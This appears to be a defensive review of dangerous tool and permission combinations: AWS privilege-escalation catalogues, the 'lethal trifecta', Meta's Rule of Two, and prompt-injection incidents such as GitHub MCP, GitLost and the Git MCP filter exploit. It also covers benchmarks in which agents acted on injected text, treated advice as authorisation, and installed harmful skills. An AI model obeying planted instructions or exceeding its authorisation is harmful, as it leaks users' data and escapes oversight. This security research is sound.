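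Seth Art, a security researcher, built a set of practice environments called IAM Vulnerable in 2021. Art added ten methods to the original 21, most of the ten after reading the source code of an existing detection tool. Art later joined Datadog, a monitoring software company, and started a larger catalogue. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) traces this history and calls each method a path.

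| Date | Catalogue | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rhino's first list | 21 |
| 2021 | IAM Vulnerable | 31 |
| August 2024 | Rhino's methods, in Agavriloae's count | 28 |
| December 2025 | Pathfinding.cloud | 65 |

*Pathfinding.cloud, Prompt Injection Taxonomy, and spectacular vulnerability disclosure write-ups* (Art and Maher, 2026) gave a count of 65 AWS privilege escalation paths in January. *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow* (Art, 2026) announced more than a dozen new ones in June.

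Part of this growth comes from finer counting, because Pathfinding.cloud lists close variants separately so that makers of detection tools can see exactly which ones they cover. Part of it is real, because Amazon keeps adding services, and Datadog Security Labs says each one brings new variations.

In many of the additions, the attacker assigns a powerful role to something new that runs code. In 2018 that might have been a function or a rented computer. By 2025 it could also be a code interpreter in Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications. Even a small variation could go unlisted for years. Rhino's original methods included assigning a role to a "stack", a group of resources that Amazon sets up from a template. Datadog Security Labs found that nobody had documented the equivalent method for a "stack set", which sets up several stacks from a template.

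A list could have covered all of these with one general rule, that nobody should be able to assign a powerful role and also create something that runs code with it. The testers of Felidar Guardian needed the same kind of general lesson from Splinter Twin. Willison's warning about combining private data, text from outsiders and an outbound channel is also general, because it names abilities rather than particular tools. Somebody still has to decide whether each new service or tool has one of the listed abilities, but they can do this once, when it arrives, instead of discovering each dangerous combination separately.

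### Tools that check accounts

An AWS account may have hundreds of users and roles, so companies use programs to look for the listed paths. In 2021 Art tested four free tools against the 31 paths in IAM Vulnerable, and each found between 14 and 22 of them. Of the 65 paths Datadog published in 2025, 27 were missed by every open-source tool it had evaluated.

haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026) gives results for each tool. The writer made one of the five, called cloud-audit, and took 25 of the 57 test paths from its own catalogue, so its winning score of 53 means little. The results for Cloudsplaining, a tool based on Rhino's 2018 list, are more informative. It found 19 of the 21 paths on that list but only one of the other 36. If the writer's own 25 paths are left out, it still found only one of the remaining 11. Cloudsplaining did well on the paths its makers had in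 mind, but the list had aged.

Other tools search for chains of steps. They build a graph of users and roles, with an arrow from one to another wherever the first can obtain the second's powers, then follow the arrows to find who can eventually become an administrator. In haitmg.pl's test, one user could take on an intermediate role, which could in turn take on an administrator's role. Only cloud-audit and PMapper, an older graph-based tool, found that chain.

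Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026) gives an example in which only one role has direct access to some stored data, so a list of who can read the data would name only that role. But a user can take on a first role, use it to take on a second, and use that to take on the role with access. Searching a map of who can take on which role shows that the user and all three roles can get the data. Datadog had to broaden its project to include such cases because its original catalogue described only single steps from one identity to another.

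A search can find new routes only if they are made of steps the program already recognizes. PMapper found 19 of the 57 paths, partly because its last release was in January 2022 and partly because it looks only for ways to become an administrator. The steps are also hard to identify correctly, since several policies may together decide whether a user has a permission. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) describes a newer tool that evaluates these policies before it draws the map, because otherwise neither attackers nor defenders can easily tell which paths are real.

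Art's 2026 work looked for the missing arrows by having language models propose new methods of escalation and testing each one automatically in a practice account. The tests were necessary because the models also suggested methods that did not work. More than a dozen worked, even though people had been adding to the public lists for eight years. Art found them by searching rather than by waiting for an attack, which is encouraging for prediction. The results also mean that the catalogue of 65 was well short of complete six months earlier.

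Tools that check permissions can also raise false alarms. Datadog Security Labs explains that a user who is allowed to change a function's code gains nothing if the company has no functions, if the functions have no roles, or if nothing ever runs them. The makers of the tools disagree about whether to flag such cases. Cloud-audit does not flag a user who can add permissions to a role but cannot take on that role, because the user can't exploit that right. Prowler, another of the five tools, flags such a user, and the warning becomes useful if somebody later lets the user take on the role.

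Even a complete list would not help a company that never checked its account against it. TechNadu's *AI-Assisted Cloud Intrusion Compromises AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* reports that on 28 November 2025 an intruder with stolen credentials took full control of an AWS account in eight minutes, apparently with help from AI. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes*, the intruder first tried to take on roles that usually belong to administrators. When that failed, the intruder rewrote an existing function that had a powerful role and, after a few attempts, used it to create new access keys for an administrator. Rhino had published that method in 2018 as number 17 on its first list.

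## Private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel in one agent

Rhino's list of cloud permissions aged as Amazon added services, but Simon Willison's warning of June 2025 names abilities that any tool might supply. According to Willison, an attacker can easily steal private data through an agent that has all of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could put in front of the model
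- an outbound channel that could carry the data to the attacker

Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta". It works like a minimal unsafe set of abilities, and a single tool may supply one, two or all three.

### Why two of the three are usually safe

Suppose an agent can open a company's salary file and read strangers' web pages but can't send anything out. An instruction planted in a page can make it open the file, but the figures stay inside the company. If the agent can open the file and send email but reads only text the company trusts, no attacker can tell it what to send, though it may still email the wrong person by mistake. If it reads strangers' pages and sends email but has no private data, an attacker can make it send email but has no secrets to steal.

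These pairs are usually safe, but an agent that seems to have only two of the abilities may have the third in a way people overlook. An agent that seems only to read the web can leak a salary figure by requesting an address on the attacker's server that ends with the figure, which the attacker then reads in the server's log. Willison points out that loading an image, or showing the user a link to click, can leak data in the same way. An email inbox holds private data, and since anyone can write to it, it also holds untrusted content. An agent that can read an inbox therefore needs only an outbound channel to have all three abilities.

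An ordinary email assistant needs access to private data and an outbound channel to do its job. This combination becomes dangerous when the assistant also reads text from strangers, because the model can't reliably treat that text only as data.

Developers have tried to train models to ignore planted instructions, or to filter the instructions out. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test of 12 such defences by 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had originally let through almost no attacks, but when the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Willison regards even a filter that stops 95% of attacks as a failure, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 14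 attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

Willison lists 14 products that were vulnerable to this kind of data theft, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025. Nearly all the vendors fixed the problem promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. Users who assemble their own tools have no vendor to fix it for them.

A reviewer who applies the trifecta to 50 tools makes 150 judgements, three per tool, instead of examining 19,600 triples. But one wrong judgement about a tool affects every combination that includes it.

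### The GitHub incident of May 2025

GitHub is a website where programmers keep projects in repositories, which may be public or private. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read issues and files, and open pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's files.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated a theft through the GitHub MCP server. The researchers used Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, and repositories they had set up for the test.

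| Step | Property involved |
|---|---|
| An attacker files an issue containing instructions in the user's public repository | None until the agent reads it |
| The user asks the agent to look at the open issues, and the agent reads the attacker's text | Untrusted content |
| The agent follows the text and reads the user's private repositories | Private data |
| The agent puts what it found in a pull request in the public repository | Outbound channel |

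Anyone could then read the pull request. It revealed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

The planted text, which Willison quotes in a post also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, contains praise for the project, regret that its author is not widely recognised, and a proposal to fix this by reading the descriptions of all the author's repositories and adding a chapter. A filter for hostile language would find little there, and Invariant Labs reported that many commercial detectors missed the attack. By default, the application asked the user to confirm each tool call, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

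Every tool worked as GitHub intended, so GitHub could not solve the problem by correcting the server's code. The incident also shows that tools can be awkward to label, because the same file-reading tool supplies untrusted content or private data depending on which repository the agent names.

Invariant Labs suggested letting an agent use only one repository per session. Once the agent had read the public issue, a program around it would refuse any request to open a private repository. This would stop the attack, but also block legitimate work that needs two repositories. In August, GitHub (2025) took a narrower step and began checking tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. Tokens often have a recognisable format, which makes them easier to detect than a salary or a plan to move abroad.

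Invariant Labs found the attack with an automated scanner that looks for harmful sequences of tool calls. This is encouraging for efforts to find such combinations before attackers do, but the company was promoting the scanner and did not say how many dangerous sequences it misses.

### GitLost, the same pattern a year later

The GitHub demonstration is poor evidence that the trifecta can predict anything, because Willison's June article used it as an example. Later cases are a fairer test. SiliconANGLE's *'GitLost' vulnerability let GitHub's AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that on 7 July 2026 the security company Noma disclosed GitLost, a theft through GitHub Agentic Workflows. This new feature lets programmers describe a routine job in plain language, which an AI agent then carries out whenever a certain event occurs.

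The workflow that Noma examined started when someone assigned an issue to a person. The agent then read the issue and replied with a public comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* describes how the researchers filed an issue that looked like a request from the head of sales. The agent fetched files from public and private repositories and posted their contents publicly. The attacker only had to file an issue and wait, whereas the 2025 attack required the user to ask the agent about the issues.

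GitHub had guardrails against this kind of attack. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that the researchers tried variations until adding the word "Additionally" got their request through. According to The Next Web's *'GitLost'*, the researchers believe no code change can fix the flaw. That may be true of the model's tendency to follow planted text, but an organisation can still prevent this theft by not letting the workflow read private repositories.

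A month earlier, in June, *GitInject* (2026), a study of AI agents that help to test and build software, had warned that these agents read text from anonymous users and can also access the repository and post comments. It identified this combination as the lethal trifecta. That same month, Microsoft (2026), which owns GitHub, reported prompt injection attempts in public repositories that used AI tools from several vendors. One attacker had hidden instructions in a part of an issue that web browsers don't display but the model reads.

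Microsoft advised defenders to treat a workflow that reads untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if it also has any one of secrets, tools for reading files or an outbound channel. This is stricter than the trifecta because it covers agents with only two of Willison's properties. By the time GitLost became public, people had predicted the general danger well. The organisations still at risk were the ones that hadn't checked their own workflows for it, like companies that never compared their cloud accounts with Rhino's list.

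### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker who gets an agent to delete a company's backups doesn't need an outbound channel. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (31 October 2025) deals with this by broadening two of the properties.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| A | Exposure to untrusted content | Processing untrustworthy inputs |
| B | Access to private data | Access to sensitive systems or private data |
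| C | An outbound channel | Changing state or communicating externally |

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a database record. Under Meta's rule, an agent may have at most two of the three properties in one session. A new session begins when the agent restarts without the text it was working from. If a task needs all three in one session, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must have "another reliable means of validation".

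Meta modelled the rule partly on the trifecta and partly on an older rule for Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes the older rule, which dates from 2019 and allows code in the browser to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Meta illustrates its rule with a hypothetical assistant that manages someone's email. A spam message tells the assistant to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, by keeping it away from real private data, or by requiring a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. Each option has a drawback, and the first can fail if a trusted friend forwards a stranger's message.

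The rule also allows an agent's properties to change during a session. For example, an agent might do research on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Any text an attacker planted on those web pages may still be in the agent's context, so the developer would also have to stop the agent from changing anything important in the internal systems.

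Applying the rule to one session at a time can miss a dangerous combination that spans several. PromptArmor, a company that studies the security of AI products, points out that an application's memory can carry sensitive information from one session into later ones. An agent might read a private file on Monday and remember part of it, then read a stranger's web page and send a message on Tuesday. Neither session seems to break the rule unless the developer counts the memory as private data.

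### Willison's objection and Meta's reply

Willison welcomed the Rule of Two because it covers more than data theft, but he soon objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that one pair, untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state, can do harm even without access to private data or sensitive systems, and that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

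Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. An agent without B can freely change and communicate with systems, but only ones that don't matter to the user's security. It might, for instance, work in a sandbox, where it cannot affect anything outside. Meta also changed the label on the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

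The reply answers the objection mostly by broadening B. Permission to delete a company's backups, for example, counts as both B and C, so an agent with that permission needs only untrustworthy input to have all three. This leaves the rule against changing state with two parts in practice: an agent that reads strangers' text should not change anything important without supervision. That is sensible, but whoever applies the rule must first decide what is important.

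It can be difficult to decide whether an agent has all three properties. For example, an agent with no access to private data might read customers' questions on a public forum and post answers there. A planted instruction could make it recommend a fraudulent website. A developer who regards the company's forum account as a sensitive system would conclude that the agent has all three properties and needs supervision, while one who sees the forum as just a public page would let the agent run unsupervised.

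Meta concedes that human supervision also has limits, since a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and requiring approval is disruptive or ineffective for some background tasks.

### Git and file-system servers that could run code together

Git is a program that records successive versions of the files in a repository. Anthropic maintains an MCP server for it, partly as an example of how to give agents safe access to repositories. In January 2026 the security company Cyata disclosed three weaknesses in the server (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

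Anthropic's official Git MCP server could create a repository in any folder it could reach. It also did not enforce a setting meant to confine it to one repository, and it passed an agent's input to a Git command without checking it, so an attacker could overwrite files. According to Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server*, an attacker who planted text where the agent would read it could use these weaknesses to delete files or load private ones into the model's context. The server could not send those files out directly.

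Running the attacker's own code took a second tool that could write files. Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server could do this, as could the built-in file writers of many coding tools. In outline, the two servers contributed the following:

1. The Git server turned an ordinary folder into a repository.
2. The file-system server wrote the repository's settings, including a filter, which is a command that Git runs on certain files. It also wrote the script that the filter would start.
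3. The Git server added a file to the repository. Git applied the filter, and the attacker's script ran.

Cyata's researchers first considered hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at set moments. Hooks didn't work because they run only if their files are marked as executable, and neither the file-system server nor the coding tools' file writers could mark them. The researchers then went through Git's features until they found filters, which don't need the mark. A careful reviewer who knew only about hooks might have tested the pair and wrongly approved it.

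The case is partly a bug and partly a dangerous combination. The Git server should have stayed within its limits, but the attack also depended on Git running filters and the file-system server writing files, both of which worked as intended.

In its first report, in June 2025, Cyata described the Git server's failure to check which folders it used, and Anthropic classed the report as informative. Anthropic reopened it in July after Cyata showed that an attacker could overwrite files and run code. The second report also included a new weakness that let the Git server overwrite files by itself, so the combination may not have been the only reason Anthropic took the problem more seriously.

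INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, says that version 2025.9.25 removed the tool for creating repositories. According to GitLab, the server began checking in version 2025.12.18 that any repository an agent requests lies within the one the user configured. These changes block the attack Cyata described, but Git still runs filters, so a similar attack seems possible if the file-system server can change the permitted repository's settings. Cyata advises users to install the update and check which servers run together.

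### Whether either rule would have caught the pair

A reviewer using the trifecta would probably have approved the two servers. They have access to private files, and a description file in a stranger's repository would supply the untrusted content, but neither server is an outbound channel. But a script running on someone's computer can usually connect to the internet, so together the servers create an outbound channel, which labelling the tools one at a time doesn't reveal.

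The Rule of Two does better because it calls for supervision of this agent, which reads untrustworthy text, has access to a computer that matters to its user, and can change files. But it would also call for supervision with only the file-system server installed. The developer would learn that the agent is risky, but not that adding the Git server lets an attacker run any program.

The supervisor might not notice either, because they would see requests to create a repository, write some files and add one of them to the repository, all routine in programming. Approving each call separately has the same weakness as approving each tool separately.

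As a more general precaution, reviewers could look for any tool that can write something another program will later execute. They could then treat the tool and that program together as able to run code, and assume that the agent has every property the computer makes possible.

A case from August 2026 suggests this would be useful beyond Git. ClawBeat's *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) summarises a weakness that the security company Mindguard found in Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. The user had to open a malicious project and send the agent a message. Text in the project then led the agent to read private information on the computer and write it into the tool's settings. A feature of the tool acted on those settings and sent the information out. A reviewer might easily miss that permission to edit a settings file can give an agent an outbound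 channel. Amazon has since fixed the flaw.

Blocking the most obvious outbound channel may not be enough. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on the agent that Atlassian, a software company, provides for its task tracker and document store. Organisations could restrict the agent's web searches, but it still had an outbound channel, and PromptArmor got it to send tasks and documents to an attacker's server.

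### When different administrators approve each half

Both rules depend on someone being able to see everything an agent can do. In many organisations nobody can, because each application has its own administrator. An article in The Hacker News gives the example of a developer who connects a coding tool to Slack, a workplace chat system, so that the tool can post code snippets in a channel. The Slack administrator approves the bot and the coding tool's administrator approves the outgoing connection, but neither reviews the combination. An instruction planted in a project could send confidential code to Slack, and one planted in Slack could reach the coding tool in the developer's next session.

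The example is hypothetical and comes from Reco, a company that sells software for finding such links. Reco's article also describes a real incident, but it is less convincing. In January 2026, researchers disclosed that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had left its database open. Some of the agents' private messages contained keys to other services, so accounts at several other companies were exposed too. But the open database was an ordinary security failure and would have been serious without any combination of permissions.

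Still, the gap is probably large. Suppose an agent has 50 tools, ten from each of five applications. If every administrator checks all the pairs within their own application, together they will cover 225 of the 1,225 pairs. The other 1,000 pairs span two applications, and no one reviews them. If the administrators checked triples the same way, they would cover 600 of 19,600, or about 3%.

Their approvals may also go out of date, because the approved tools can change. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors, which link these two AI applications to other companies' services, from mid-May to the end of June 2026. In that time, 931 of them changed. The most worrying changes were in 21 connectors that could previously only read data and gained tools that could create, edit or delete it. One of the listed examples is Slack's connector, which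 grew from 14 tools to 32 and gained the ability to create channels and invite people to them. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes, but its counts are specific enough to be useful.

Some connectors involve companies the administrator may not know about. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* found that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appeared to pass requests to a second AI service.

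People who install their own software can create the same gap. Constantin reports in *AI agent security* (2026) that the security company Manifold found a weakness in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model act on web pages. The extension waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks but did not check that a person had clicked, so another extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Checking for real clicks would fix that bug, but a user deciding whether to install the other extension would have had little reason to think about what Claude could read.

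One remedy is to make someone responsible for each agent as well as each application. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential alone doesn't settle which actions an agent may take, and tells security teams to check whom the agent is acting for. The Hacker News article suggests giving every agent a named owner and a review date. It also recommends a check before an agent that can read data in one application gains permission to write in another.

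The administrators could help by labelling their tools with the properties in the two rules. The Slack administrator knows who can read each channel, and the coding tool's administrator knows which projects are confidential, so the agent's owner would only need to combine their labels. The owner would also need to be told about changes outside the agent. If someone invites a supplier into the Slack channel, a tool that used to reach only colleagues becomes an outbound channel, even though nobody has changed the agent's permissions.

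## SCR-Bench, a test of skills alone and together

Labeling an agent's tools shows a reviewer what the agent could do, but not how often it would do it. Yi Xie and colleagues studied this in June 2026 with SCR-Bench (short for skill composition risk), which runs agents with skills separately and then in sequence. *STAC*, a 2025 study of Sequential Tool Attack Chaining by Li, He and colleagues, had already shown that tool calls that look harmless one at a time can do harm together. The most useful part of SCR-Bench is its controls, which show how much harm occurs without the full sequence.

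The agents work in a mock environment with imitation files, services, logs and schedules. A trial counts as harmful only if a specified bad event happens there, such as the installation of a harmful skill; merely describing a risky action does not count. Each of the three tests covers a different way one skill can affect what an agent does next. Xie and colleagues used ten models, but only the third test included all of them.

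### One skill finds a target for another

Suppose one skill lists the devices on an office network, and another can switch off any device by name. A user asks the agent to deal with equipment that seems idle. The agent takes a name from the list and uses the second skill to switch off that device, which is the server that controls the door locks. The first skill can't switch anything off, and the second had no target until the agent supplied one.

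The first test has 150 cases built on this pattern, covering device control, access permissions, network settings, reporting and scheduled tasks. Each case has five conditions: a baseline, the first skill alone, the second skill alone, both skills with a neutral prompt, and both skills with an explicit prompt. The neutral prompt describes an ordinary task and leaves the agent to decide whether to connect the skills. The explicit prompt instructs the agent to find a target with one skill and act on it with the other. Nine models attempted every case five times in each condition, for a total of 3,750 trials per model.

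A trial counted as harmful only if the agent found a target and changed that same target. This excludes trials in which the agent used both skills for unrelated purposes. The table gives the percentage of harmful trials. There were none in the baseline or with the first skill alone.

| Model | Second skill alone | Both, neutral prompt | Both, explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 91.5 | 92.5 |
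| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7 | 75.5 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6 | 48.1 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3 | 30.0 | 41.9 |
| GLM-5 | 0.7 | 26.4 | 30.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3 | 25.5 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Average | 1.4 | 33.6 | 35.9 |

Strictly, the second skill alone should have scored zero, because a harmful trial needs a target from the first skill. In the few harmful runs, the agent probably found the target some other way.

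Few of the models were close to the 33.6% average. DeepSeek-V4 and MiniMax-M2.7 produced more than half of the harmful outcomes under the neutral prompt. With the two Claude models, both skills together did no more harm under that prompt than the second skill alone. The pairs are still dangerous combinations, but how often they do harm depends heavily on the model.

Newer models can be less safe. GPT-5.5 did harm in 48.1% of neutral trials, compared with 4.4% for GPT-5.4. A developer who had tested a pair of skills with the older model would need to repeat the test after switching to the newer one.

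### One skill's endorsement makes a later action seem safe

In the second test, an agent has to decide whether to install a skill that is in fact harmful. For example, a reviewing skill that doesn't install anything itself might report that a package has passed a security audit, and the agent might install the package because of it. Xie and colleagues gave each of five models 401 installation decisions without such an endorsement and 401 with one.

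Without an endorsement, four of the models never installed the harmful skill, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview installed it 22 times (5.5%). With an endorsement, Claude Opus 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.7 installed it all 401 times, Gemini 392 times and GPT-5.4 387 times, but Claude Opus 4.6 only 101 times (25.2%). The results can therefore appear as "above 96.5% on four of five models" or as an average of 83.9%.

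This effect is very large, but it fits the idea of a dangerous combination less well than the first test does, because one of the components, the skill being installed, is harmful by itself. Security reviews exist largely so that people can trust them, so part of the problem is that the review was wrong. Still, someone checking permissions could easily miss the danger, because a skill that only writes reports seems to need few restrictions.

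Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of harm in the first test but tied for the highest in the second. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that different benchmarks rank models in contradictory ways, and here the same is true of two parts of one benchmark. Developers therefore can't safely use a model's results with one kind of combination to choose it for another.

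### Advice mistaken for authorisation

The third test has 118 cases in which an agent decides whether to approve a risky request, in areas such as finance, privacy, security and personnel. For example, suppose a finance skill comments that a payment to a new supplier looks consistent with company policy, but only a manager may authorise the payment and no manager has. An agent that approves it has treated advice as authorisation. Ten models decided each case five times in each context.

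The table gives the average percentage of risky approvals. The test of plain findings has results for only 52 cases because the others failed a stricter audit that Xie and colleagues applied to that test.

| What the agent has seen before deciding | All 118 cases | The 52 audited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated material | 15.7 | 14.6 |
| A description of a related task, with no advice from a skill | 27.0 | 35.1 |
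| A skill's plain findings | Not reported | 18.4 |
| A skill's stronger advice, without formal authorisation | 34.0 | 39.6 |

The 71.8% increase in the paper's summary is the relative size of the rise from 15.7% to 27.0%, calculated before rounding. The absolute rise is 11.3 percentage points. The related description has two results, 27.0% for all cases and 35.1% for the 52 audited cases. In the other 66 cases, the averages imply a much smaller rise, from about 17% to 21%.

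The more important problem is that the rise to 27.0% occurred without any advice from a skill. The agent saw an ordinary description of a related task, so the rise is evidence that context affects approvals, not that agents mistake one skill's advice for authorisation. The further rise of 7 points, to 34.0%, when a skill gave strong advice is better evidence of that mistake. A skill's plain findings led to far fewer risky approvals than the task description alone, possibly because a concrete finding gives the agent a reason to be careful.

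The models again differed widely. Kimi-K2 approved 47.3% of risky requests after unrelated material and 88.4% after strong advice, while GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 9.5% to 7.3%. This mechanism has the weakest support of the three.

### The chance of taking a path and the chance of harm

Xie and colleagues call a sequence of skills a path, and split its risk into two factors:

path risk = chance that the agent takes the path × chance of harm once it has taken it

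Both chances depend on the context, including the user's request and anything the agent has already read. Suppose an agent has one skill that reads staff records and another that posts updates to a public page. If it passes material from the first to the second in 5% of sessions, and 20% of those posts reveal something private, the path risk is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1% per session.

An agent with many skills has many paths. If it has 20 independent paths, each with a 1% risk of harm, the chance of at least one harm in a session is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. For *N* independent paths with an average risk of *r*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ.

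Xie and colleagues offer this formula as an approximation and do not claim that real failures are independent. If a single poisoned web page would set off all 20 paths or none of them, the chance of harm stays at 1%. If no two of the harms ever occur in the same session, the chances add up to 20%. Any other dependence gives a result between 1% and 20%.

The formula is also misleading if it includes every possible path. An agent with 50 skills has 2,450 ordered pairs, and an average risk of 1% per pair would make harm almost certain in every session. Real agents are not that dangerous, so most pairs must have a risk at or near zero. A developer needs to know how many paths have a real chance of causing harm, and can't learn that by counting skills.

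The two prompts in the first test allow a rough estimate of the separate factors. If the explicit prompt always made the agent take the path, its 35.9% would be the chance of harm once the agent had taken it. The neutral prompt's 33.6% would be both factors multiplied together, so the chance of taking the path would be 33.6 ÷ 35.9, or about 94%. The assumption may not hold, because an agent may refuse an explicit instruction, but the estimate suggests that the neutral tasks nearly always led the agents to take the path.

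Agents may be much less likely to take a path in ordinary work than in SCR-Bench. *Skill Roulette* (2026) points out that a skill has an effect only if the agent invokes it and follows its instructions. In a small experiment in *mimeo* (2026), where the skills held profiles of well-known AI researchers, the agent loaded the installed skill in only 5 of 16 runs. If a path needed two skills and the agent loaded each independently at that rate, it would load both in about 10% of runs. If the chance of harm afterwards stayed at 35.9%, the path risk would fall from 33.6% to about 3.5%.

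### From constructed tests to ordinary use

The cases in SCR-Bench contain skills that can combine badly and tasks that bring them together. The 33.6% harm rate applies to those cases, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary sessions with two skills end badly. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their mock environment leaves out the variety of skills in public registries, the restrictions in deployed software and the disorder of real work. A search called ChainFuzzer looks for vulnerabilities in real applications, which SCR-Bench does not do.

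These limits are common in the field. *ANCHOR* (2026) criticises agent safety benchmarks because their harmful tasks are often artificial and not based on documented harms. In *CoSA*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about their own experiments, in which they deliberately triggered specific combinations of skills. Such experiments can show how conflicts arise, but not how often agents would choose those combinations unprompted.

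Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Runaway Reaction* that pairs of public skills chosen for their ability to cause a particular harm caused it in 17.0% of trials under a benign prompt, compared with 3.1% for random pairs. Even the 3.1% doesn't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use, since people don't install skills at random and may never use two of them in the same task.

Studies of public registries give some idea of how common dangerous pairs are. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) took 651 skills from the ClawHub registry, each of which passed their checks on its own. A program flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs because the two skills together had a forbidden set of abilities, such as reading files and sending data out. One person audited a sample of 200 flagged pairs, and the results suggest that about 18% of all flagged pairs, or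 roughly 4% of all pairs, were real risks. The estimate depends on that one auditor, who could see the verdicts of two language models before deciding.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* and found far fewer dangerous chains. Their program linked two skills only if the agent could see the first skill's output and pass it to the second. Among 1,062 popular ClawHub skills, which make about 563,000 pairs, only 1.48% of the links between compatible types of data passed this test. The program found 13 dangerous chains among these skills, and 612 among all 13,598 skills that the registry had marked clean. There may be more, because the program limited its search to keep it manageable.

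Wang and colleagues counted pairs whose abilities could plausibly do harm, while Li and colleagues counted only chains that their program could trace from beginning to end. Dangerous combinations therefore exist among published skills, but estimates of how many there are vary enormously with the definition.

In one test by Wang and colleagues, a dangerous pair of skills did not make models more likely to comply with an openly harmful request, which seems to contradict the first SCR-Bench test. They sent six models the same request and changed only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, in 12 with an unrelated pair and in 11 with the dangerous pair. The likely reason for the difference is that a combination matters most when it supplies something the user's request does not. This request already specified the harmful action, and the models only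 had to agree to it in a written reply. In SCR-Bench, the agent had to get a target from one skill and act on it through the other.

A developer could estimate the two factors separately for a given agent. Logs of ordinary sessions would show how often the agent passes data from one skill to another, and tests in a mock environment would show how often harm follows. This would estimate accidental harm reasonably well but attacks poorly, because an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the agent combine skills in a way it otherwise almost never would. When Li and colleagues planted such instructions for the 612 chains they had found, the attacks succeeded 79.2% of the time on average, across three agent programs and three models.

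## ChainFuzzer, a search backward from harmful actions

A developer can't examine every chain that 50 tools could form, but most chains end in something harmless, such as a summary or a calendar entry. In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) describe a program that starts from the few tools able to do serious damage and works backward to the tools that could pass data to them. They tried it on 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total.

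### Working backward from a sink

A sink is a tool call where harm would occur. ChainFuzzer looks for sinks by scanning the tools' source code for a list of risky functions, such as those that run a system command or query a database. A tool counts only if its inputs can affect what the risky function does, so a tool that always runs the same command doesn't count. Of the 998 tools, 199 were sinks, or about ten per application.

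ChainFuzzer then looks for tools that could supply each sink's inputs. It links two tools directly if the output of one fits the input of the other. It also links them if one can save something, such as a file or database record, that the other later reads or runs.

Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The backward search would go like this:

1. It starts from a tool that runs a file. Whoever controls the file's contents controls what runs.
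2. Another tool can write such a file, so the stored file links the two.
3. The writing tool needs some content, which a download tool can return.
4. The download tool needs a web address, which a search tool can return.

The agent carries out the chain in the opposite order. It searches for a patch, downloads a result, saves it and runs it. Each step is a sensible part of fixing a bug, but if the search leads to a file that an attacker wrote, the agent runs the attacker's program.

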